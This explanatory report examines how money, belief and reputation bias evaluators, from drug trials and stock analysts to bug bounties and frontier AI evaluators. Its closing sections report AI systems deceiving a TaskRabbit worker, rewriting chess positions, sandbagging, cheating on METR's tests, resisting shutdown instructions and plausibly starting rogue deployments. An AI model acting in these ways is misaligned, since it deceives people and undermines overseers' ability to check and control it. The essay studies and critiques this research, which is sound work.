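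At face value, belief shifts results more than money does, but the intervals overlap, and differences between the trials could explain the whole gap. Patients and therapists know which talking therapy they are using, whereas drug trials can often hide the treatment from everyone. Dragioti and colleagues also mostly looked at trials comparing therapies with waiting lists or usual care, where an enthusiastic investigator has more influence over how the two groups fare than in a trial comparing two drugs.

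Money and belief also overlap within each kind of trial. Someone who invents a therapy may earn money from books and training courses. This is probably most likely for developers who also trained or supervised the therapists, the group for whom Dragioti and colleagues found an especially large effect. Drug company scientists may have spent ten years on a molecule and sincerely believe in it. So neither kind of trial separates the effect of belief from the effect of money.

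The evidence still counts against treating belief as a smaller problem than money. Allegiance is associated with a tilt in results at least roughly as large as the one associated with funding, even though much less money is at stake in psychotherapy. An institution that bans payments from companies but ignores its evaluators' allegiances has therefore dealt with only one of the two likely sources of bias. Funders do have more control over publication, however, because they can often decide whether a trial appears at all. An enthusiastic professor can withhold a disappointing study, but a company can withhold a whole series of studies by other people.

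It is less certain how these findings carry over to judgements of risk. The allegiance studies measured how much patients improved, not whether enthusiasts overlook the harm a therapy does. The evidence on money and risk comes from the four papers in the Cochrane review. People who overrate a drug's benefits may well underrate its dangers, as the affect heuristic predicts. But regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers look for side effects, so a company that hides them takes a risk that it doesn't take by exaggerating a benefit.

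## Does reputation correct the tilt? Financial analysts and security researchers

An evaluator who gives a slanted verdict risks being found out. Financial analysts and security researchers are a good test of whether that risk keeps evaluators accurate, because other people can often check their findings later and because the two groups have opposite incentives. In the 1990s, analysts could earn more by praising companies, while security researchers gain money and standing by finding faults.

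### Analysts whose banks had sold the shares

A company making an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, hires an investment bank as underwriter to set the price and find buyers. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. If an analyst criticises a company that has just paid the bank a large fee, the bank may lose its next fee. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted a Morgan Stanley memo that called for the whole firm to accept "that we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

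Analysts also had a reputation to protect. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, explain that analysts' pay depended partly on an annual poll in which more than 750 money managers and institutions ranked them on criteria such as stock picking and earnings estimates. Pay also depended on the revenue analysts brought in, and those who helped win underwriting business could get bonuses two to four times as large. These incentives partly aligned. In surveys, about 75% of executives who had taken a company public said the reputation of a bank's research was a key reason for choosing that bank. A good reputation therefore made an analyst more useful for winning the business that caused the conflict.

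Michaely and Womack collected 214 "buy" recommendations for companies that had gone public in 1990 and 1991. Stocks recommended by the underwriters' own analysts did worse than those recommended by other analysts. If inside knowledge mattered most, the underwriters' picks should have done better, because an underwriter examines a company closely before selling its shares. The returns below are relative to companies of similar size.

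| | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Buy recommendations | 112 | 102 |
| Average return in the 30 days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Average return in the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Average return over the next year | −5.3% | +13.1% |
| Median return over the next year | −11.6% | +3.5% |
| Stocks that beat similar companies over that year | 41% | 51% |

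Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend a stock after it had fallen, as you would expect if they were trying to support its price. They weren't simply worse analysts, because at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, analysts' picks among other banks' IPOs did better than their picks among their own bank's. If the two kinds of pick were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

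A rival explanation is selection, in which a company hires the bank that thinks most highly of it, so the underwriter's analysts could be honest and still too optimistic. Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between the two explanations, and 23 of them, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers, preferred the one in which analysts lower their standards to please clients. Those bankers' answers deserve some weight because they went against the bankers' own interest. But the questionnaire left out a third possibility, which Moore and colleagues' theory of moral seduction would predict, that analysts become sincerely attached to the company while working on the sale. Michaely and Womack concede that this also fits most of their results.

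O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, avoided part of the selection problem by looking at how quickly analysts changed their recommendations. Analysts whose bank had a relationship with the company were slower than others to downgrade a stock and quicker to upgrade it from "hold". Attachment to the company might explain the slower downgrades, which are hard to attribute to a high initial opinion.

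Reputation seems to have protected some of the analysts' work from the tilt. In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) found that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than other analysts, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Investors soon find out whether an earnings forecast was right, but a growth forecast takes years to check, and "buy" is vague enough that an analyst can explain away a bad result.

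Some legal scholars think investors benefited from the conflict. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that favourable research let underwriters pass on good inside information that securities law made too costly to state openly, and made their promises of a high offering price more believable. Favourable research may have done this in some cases, but the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended lagged behind those that other banks' analysts picked, which should not have happened if the research had mostly carried good inside information.

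### Opinions that analysts don't publish

Analysts can also mislead investors by staying silent. In *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, McNichols and O'Brien (1997) studied which companies analysts choose to follow. According to a summary by Stanford University, analysts start covering a stock when they have favourable information and drop it when their information turns bad, so the bad news rarely appears in their last report. Companies that analysts had just added earned a higher return on shareholders' money than those they already covered. Dropped companies earned less, and companies that no analyst in the sample covered earned the least.

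Suppose that ten analysts honestly value a share at 14, 16, 17, 19, 20, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 26 dollars, and that their average of $20 is correct. The three with the lowest values decide that the company isn't worth their time and publish nothing. The remaining seven average $21.90, almost 10% too high, yet an investor could interview all seven without finding any bias. A reputation for accuracy gives the three silent analysts no reason to publish, because nobody judges analysts on forecasts they didn't publish.

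Readers can still learn something from a lack of coverage. In *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016), Charles Lee and Eric So assume that analysts with limited time prefer to cover companies they expect to do well. They found that companies with unusually high coverage for their size and other characteristics later outperformed those with unusually low coverage by about 0.8 percentage points a month.

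### The settlement of 2003

In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published internal emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts disparaged internet stocks that they were rating highly in public. The emails are evidence against the idea that biased professionals rarely know they are biased, because at least some of these analysts did.

In April 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in the Global Research Settlement. They could no longer tie analysts' pay to investment banking revenue or send analysts to pitch for underwriting business. For five years they had to give customers independent research as well as their own. They also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets, so investors could compare them with what happened.

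Recommendations had already become less optimistic by then. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of "buy" ratings fell from 74% in mid-2000 to 42% in June 2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. Share prices collapsed during that period, which would have made even honest analysts less optimistic, but new rules from 2002 also forced banks to disclose how many of their ratings were buys and sells.

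*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts with a banking tie were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Buy recommendations became rarer and more informative to investors, while recommendations overall became less informative.

In the most useful study of the settlement, *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared banks that signed it with banks that didn't. They found that the tilt toward clients shrank substantially at the banks that signed. At the others it was strong both before and after, even though the industry's new general rules applied to them too. This counts against relying on reputation alone, since every bank had a reputation to lose throughout. The study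 doesn't separate the effect of the legal penalties from that of the bad publicity, because the same banks got both.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, though the two agencies did much the same job. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment.

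One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so changes in the economy or in who was borrowing don't explain the convergence. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher grade.

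The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point, saving it about $51,000 a year in 1974. The agencies' wish to stay credible may be part of the reason the rise was small.

The experiment shows that who paid affected the ratings, but not which ratings were right. Investors have preferences too, since one who already owns a bond wants a high rating and one who hopes to buy it cheaply wants a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings when investors paid. S&P's ratings might therefore have been too harsh before 1974.

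Later defaults could settle this, and Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, used them to study a related question. Companies that had been with a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they didn't default less often. If their ratings were better only because the agency knew them better, they should have defaulted less. Investors seem to have noticed, since they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

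The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the system in which issuers pay for their own credit ratings. It argues that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones, even among the mortgage products at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. That shows the rating agencies could rank securities, but they could still have rated all of them too generously. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it gave its top rating in 2006. Investors could judge corporate bond ratings against most of a century of experience, but many of the mortgage products were new and had little record to check ratings against. The fees for rating them were also large. People who write about AI policy often cite this episode as a warning.

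### People paid to find faults

Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker could use. Most follow some form of coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker in private and set a deadline after which they will publish the details, whether or not there is a fix. The deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw, and the private period gives it time to do so before attackers learn the details. Many companies also pay bounties for valid reports, usually larger ones for more serious flaws.

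Reputation works well for one part of a security researcher's job, which is showing that a flaw exists. The researcher normally has to show how to reproduce the flaw, and the maker, who would like to prove the researcher wrong, can check within hours or days. A researcher who keeps reporting flaws that don't exist soon loses the maker's attention.

How much a flaw matters is harder to check. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer answers standard questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and what an attacker could do with it, and a formula turns the answers into a number. A score of 7 or more is "high" and 9 or more is "critical". A high score brings the finder a bigger bounty and more attention, while the maker usually prefers a low one.

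Even people with nothing at stake score the same vulnerability differently. Wunder and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score common kinds of vulnerability and found that they answered several of the questions inconsistently. When 59 of them later scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings. CVSS scores look more objective than they are because they come from a set of questions and a formula. Scoring a vulnerability leaves room for incentives to influence the result, much as scoring an offender's character did for the forensic experts.

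#### The St. Jude case

A small security company, MedSec, found vulnerabilities in pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. In 2016, instead of warning St. Jude privately, it took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. MedSec would earn more if Muddy Waters' bet against St. Jude paid off. Muddy Waters published its accusations on 25 August, and St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% that day. MedSec said it had doubted that St. Jude would act on a private warning.

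The financial conflict of interest was clear, and it created an incentive to overstate the risk. St. Jude called the report false and sued. Researchers at the University of Michigan tried to reproduce one of the claimed faults and concluded that the evidence didn't establish it, because the same signs could have a harmless cause.

In January 2017, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities that could let an unauthorised person interfere with an implant, and St. Jude released a fix. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack and said the devices' benefits outweighed their risks. Later that year, the agency approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States.

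MedSec and Muddy Waters were therefore right that serious flaws existed, and anyone who dismissed the report because of who profited from it would have been wrong. They were less reliable about what would follow. Muddy Waters had warned of a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years, but the devices stayed on sale, and Abbott Laboratories completed its planned purchase of the company that January.

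Investors listened to Muddy Waters partly because of its reputation. In 2011 it had accused the timber company Sino-Forest of fraud, and Sino-Forest collapsed the next year. But a short seller can take its profit when the price falls, and the regulator's verdict came more than four months later. A firm with a strong record can therefore profit from an exaggeration well before any damage to its reputation affects whether people believe its next claim.

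### When reports became cheap

Bounty programmes rely on reports taking effort to write, and AI has removed much of that effort. If a stranger could generate a plausible report for $1, and one report in a hundred earned a $500 bounty, a hundred reports would cost the sender $100 and bring in $500 on average. If each report took an hour to check, the software's maintainers, who are often unpaid, would spend a hundred hours to find one flaw. Bounty programmes pay for correct reports but don't charge for wrong ones, and a sender who uses a new name each time has no reputation to lose.

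Something like this happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, closed its bug bounty at the end of January 2026, after the share of valid reports had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%. In October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that it did so because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes the pause as temporary and notes that Google had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs.

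Three days after the news about Google, Anthropic wrote that maintainers had gone from receiving mostly worthless AI reports to receiving good ones. Both accounts can be true, because careful teams and careless strangers use the same kinds of model. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had managed to review only about 6,000.

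#### Two readings of one ledger

Anthropic sells the model it uses to evaluate other people's software. Since April 2026 its Project Glasswing has given outside organisations access to powerful models for finding flaws, and the company keeps a public ledger of what its models find in open-source software. A long list of serious flaws makes the model look capable and supports Anthropic's warnings about what such models could do in the wrong hands.

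VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is the ledger's main critic. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patches on its dashboard for the same date. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two sources and finds VulnCheck's individual numbers correct but its interpretation of them partly wrong. VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic included every reported flaw for which it knew maintainers had released a patch.

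The choice of denominator matters even more.

| What counts as fixed | As a share of all 37,966 candidates | As a share of the 5,087 reported to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 217 ledger entries marked "fixed" | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 known patches | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The last figure is the fairest of the four, since maintainers can't be expected to fix a flaw nobody has told them about. It is still low, partly because many of the reports are recent. In May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, or 6%, according to Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. The share has roughly doubled since then, although Anthropic has changed how it counts. VulnCheck's claim that fixes have stalled depends on the number of entries the ledger labels "fixed", which rose from 202 to 217 in two months.

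VulnCheck also noticed that the ledger's duplicates had jumped from 2 to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. So the jump is better evidence that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, which is why it lowered three of its published totals in November.

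Anthropic's most flattering figure is a "true positive rate" of 94.2%. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. The firms reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and "real" includes bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer won't fix. Anthropic says all this on the dashboard, and calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without the outside check.

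Maintainers' experience has been less impressive than one would expect from the 94.2% rate. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg received 45 reports about curl from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, 6 were of low severity, and 9 were undecided. One can't use these results to adjust the 94.2% rate, because that rate covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and because curl is unusually well inspected and its easy flaws were found long ago.

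Severity ratings show the finder's tilt more clearly. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers rate only some findings, so the two percentages may cover different flaws, and maintainers have reasons to play down faults in their own software. But VulnCheck reported in June that Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude overestimated severity compared with third parties.

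#### Why a count of flaws is not a measure of risk

VulnCheck counts 93,450 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by early November and attributes 442 of them to Anthropic. These counts don't measure risk, which depends on how likely an attacker is to use a flaw and how much damage would follow. Suppose one program has 200 known flaws, each with a 0.1% chance this year of causing a $50,000 loss. Its expected loss is $10,000. Another program has two flaws, each with a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss, so its expected loss is $200,000, twenty times that of the first.

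The count also depends on how hard people look. If researchers search more thoroughly, the number of known flaws rises even though the software hasn't changed. If maintainers then fix those flaws, the software becomes safer in the same year that its record looks worse.

VulnCheck counts attacks as well as flaws. It knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, and concludes that the danger is smaller than Anthropic's launch implied. That may be right, but a programme that worked perfectly would also have few attacks to report, because flaws found early can be fixed before anybody attacks. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

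Delay adds risk that totals don't measure. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic also admits that some serious flaws had passed its existing 90-day deadline without publication, and gives their maintainers another 30 days. A deadline commits the finder as well as the maintainer, and outsiders can't easily tell when a finder misses one unless the finder tells them.

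### When reputation works

An evaluator fears for their reputation only if people can tell good evaluations from bad ones. Telling them apart can take a lot of data, even when the outcome arrives within a year. In Michaely and Womack's sample, 41% of the underwriters' picks and 51% of the others' beat similar companies. An investor counting successes would need about 390 recommendations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. No single analyst makes nearly that many in a year. Earnings forecasts are easier to judge because each one misses by a measurable amount, and reported software flaws are easier still to judge.

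For reputation to correct the tilt, employers must also care about accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed analysts as they changed jobs. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move to a prestigious firm, as the argument from reputation predicts. But among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones did better. Careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism for analysts who covered companies their own bank had underwritten.

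Rivals can help by exposing each other's mistakes, but competition can also make evaluators more lenient. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained ground, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. A company that can choose among three agencies can hire the most lenient. Anyone can inspect open-source software without the maintainers' permission, so competition there doesn't reward leniency. Likewise, VulnCheck could criticise Anthropic's ledger without being hired, and Cornelißen could then check VulnCheck. All of them had something to promote, including Cornelißen, who runs a small AI service for finding flaws. Their errors still came to light within days because the numbers were public.

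Finally, reputation can correct bias only if someone keeps track of evaluators' records, and readers differ in how well they do this. Lin and McNichols found that share prices fell further after a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst than after a "hold" from anyone else, presumably because investors guessed that it meant "sell". Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, covered all kinds of investment banking business and both existing and potential clients. They confirmed that conflicted analysts were more optimistic, but concluded from prices and trading that the market as a whole discounted their opinions properly. That is more reassuring than Michaely and Womack's finding, though some investors can still be misled when the market as a whole is not. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, found that large investors adjusted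 for analysts' optimism while small ones followed the recommendations literally. In the experiment on investor-paid ratings, participants' bias shrank when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, so evaluators may be less biased when they expect an expert audience.

Anthropic's ledger makes scorekeeping easier in one respect. Before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic publishes a code computed from the flaw's description and any severity ratings it has by then. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but it would no longer match the text if anyone altered it. Once the details are public, a reader can confirm what Claude originally said and compare it with the maintainer's verdict. In early November the ledger covered 7,349 of the 37,966 findings, because Anthropic publishes codes only for those it has reported or plans to report, and nobody outside the company can score the others.

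## What is known about the evaluators of advanced AI

Stock analysts and security researchers have track records that other people can check, but no AI catastrophe has happened that would show which AI safety evaluators judged well. We therefore can't tell from a track record whether these evaluators lean toward leniency or alarm. We know a fair amount about who pays them, what they admit about their dealings with developers, and how METR has judged material that a developer had already judged. Claims that these facts make the findings lenient or alarmist are usually inferences, and critics on both sides tend to make them quickly.

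### Who evaluates and who pays

Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing how the model was tested and what the tests found. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran about 166, or slightly more than two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some get money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate.

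Most of what the public reads about a new model's risks comes from people who know the model best but have a direct financial conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the field of outside evaluators as a small number of specialised private organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Only a few developers take part.

Outside evaluators get their money from a small set of charities, companies and governments. Their funding is more concentrated than chance would produce, which is unsurprising because few donors can afford to support a research organisation. But evaluators who rely on the same donors may share a bias, and averaging their opinions won't remove it. The mapping of funding ties covers only those that evaluators and funders disclose.

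Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress, publishes its accounts in unusual detail. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million since 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The $47.8 million is about 96% of the total donations with stated amounts. Epoch has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it holds some AI and semiconductor shares because it expects them to pay off in the situations where its work matters most. It says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

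METR has a broader set of donors, but METR and Epoch both list Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. People also move between organisations. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman discusses as part of the evaluators' network. Longview's pooled funds are among METR's donors.

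These links are public, but we can only guess whether they lead evaluators to overstate or understate risks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so he could profit from reassuring findings, but he has also warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. An evaluator who wanted to please him would therefore struggle to tell whether he preferred reassuring or alarming findings.

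There is somewhat better evidence that a developer's interests or beliefs affect which risks it tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 evaluations from outside sources. The developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy, labour and environmental costs was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on environmental impact was declining. A company has commercial reasons to say little about its electricity use, but its safety team may also sincerely think that other dangers matter more, and it is hard to tell from the reports which reason explains the gaps.

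#### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known dispute about undisclosed funding in AI evaluation concerned Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems released in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know OpenAI was involved.

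In January 2025 Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner, and that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. The public version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and used less computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that anyone cheated. Epoch now promises to disclose its sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

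The episode is a clear failure of disclosure, but it is hard to say how a biased FrontierMath score would have affected anyone's view of risk. A high score helps OpenAI sell the model and also worries people who fear capable AI. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat scary results to their own advantage, partly by choosing who gets access and what to feature in the system card. If Leicht is right, an evaluator can be lenient toward a developer and still raise alarm about AI, because a developer may welcome a report that its model is powerful and slightly frightening, provided that the report doesn't delay the release.

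### What METR has disclosed about its own work

The best evidence of a pull toward leniency comes from METR. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller judgement calls.

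Any company could leave the pilot without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its non-public information. The published report includes four companies, so readers can't tell whether another began and withdrew. The same problem arose with the stock analysts who stopped covering a company when their information about it turned bad, except that here the company being assessed decides whether to withdraw.

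METR also set what it called a relatively high bar for objecting to companies' redactions. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims.

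According to a comment on the report, this last admission means that METR withheld criticism to preserve its relationships. METR says it left these claims out because none was solidly defensible or particularly relevant to the core assessment, and those are good reasons to leave a claim out of any report. Readers would also want to know whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard, because an evaluator who drops weak claims only when they are unflattering is doing what the evaluator of the invoice agent did by looking for excuses only among the bad runs.

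Despite the pressure, the report was not reassuring. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report and saw a draft only a week before publication. If relationships slanted the work, they seem to have affected the details and the process more than the main conclusion.

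METR voluntarily disclosed all this, along with the social ties and shared office that Gyges cites against it. An evaluator that felt the same pressures but did not disclose them would look more independent, so the number of conflicts an evaluator admits partly reflects how candid it is.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Almost nobody who tests unreleased models could meet the requirement of operational independence if it were read strictly. METR, for example, refuses developers' cash but can't study an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates.

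#### Evidence that readers could not see

In autumn 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

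That explanation is plausible, because a company that mainly wanted to look safe would have had more reason to object to the alarming conclusion than to the evidence. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. An evaluator's attitude can influence a conclusion most when the evidence is this ambiguous, as with the forensic experts' psychopathy scores.

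METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Readers don't always get that much information. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report that relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out this non-public material.

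### Scheming models and signing apes

Other evaluators have made the most careful argument that the field leans toward alarm. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AISI argue that research on AI scheming repeats mistakes psychologists made fifty years ago when they tried to teach apes to talk. Scheming is when an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals people didn't intend it to have.

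In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee named Washoe as if she were a child, and taught her 132 signs. Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson, who taught a gorilla named Koko, called herself Koko's mother. These researchers loved their animals, stood to become famous if the animals could talk, and mostly wrote down the impressive moments without asking how often such things would happen by chance.

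Herbert Terrace was just as hopeful at first. He imagined taking his chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa to interpret for wild apes. But he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. After many hours with the videos, he saw that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was a repetitive 16-sign plea for an orange. Terrace published the result, and funders withdrew from the field. His enthusiasm hadn't stopped him from finding the problem once he had a complete record.

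Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk of motivated reasoning in research on AI scheming. Most AI safety researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI, so they may read too much into a model's odd behaviour. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that expects AI to surpass humans soon.

Complaints about the evaluators' methods are more specific. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing, which the model couldn't do. The team that ran this evaluation later became METR.

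Other studies had weak controls. In one paper on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told some models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and found that they gave more wrong answers than models told to answer correctly. This may show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess found that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the pieces' positions in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that figure as good evidence but object that the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which could just be bad ones.

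They suspect that the cover story is often the main reason a result seems alarming. If someone tells a model to finish its maths problems at all costs and then tells it to shut down, and it sometimes carries on, the result sounds like resistance to human control. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, but nobody would call that an existential risk.

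Readers can check most of these criticisms, and several seem right. The claim about motive is weaker, for much the same reason that Cope and Allison's was in obesity research. Summerfield and colleagues did not compare scheming papers with, for example, enthusiasts' papers about what AI can do, so they can't show that worried researchers are more careless than enthusiastic ones. Weak controls and striking anecdotes are common in a fast-moving field where people publish before peer review, if they seek it at all. Summerfield and colleagues also don't argue that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models, and they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

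Defenders of the research can reply that if the harm could be catastrophic, it's useful to know that a model can be made to deceive its user at all, even in a contrived scenario. The paper on deceptive stock trading presents its result as this kind of existence proof. An existence proof doesn't show how often the behaviour will happen, but newspapers tend to report it as if it did.

The field has also changed since the critique appeared. In September 2025, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI published a study that counted covert actions across many test environments and compared the rates before and after training meant to reduce them. This is much closer to Terrace's method than to the anecdote about a swan. And when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests in 2026, nobody had written an elaborate scenario to tempt it. Cheating on a test is very different from having a secret plan, but it makes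 it harder to attribute all such behavior to the researchers' scripts.

The ape studies were less conclusive than the comparison suggests. The Gardners replied that Terrace's method had produced Nim's poor result, because his drills had taught Nim to imitate and beg. A sceptic's choice of test can also favour the sceptic's view.

### Whether the worried know more

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which the least concerned were also the least familiar with safety concepts. This fits the explanation, which some people hold, that evaluators are worried because they have studied the subject. Only 21% of the sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as their own survival. Even so, 78% agreed that technical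 AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

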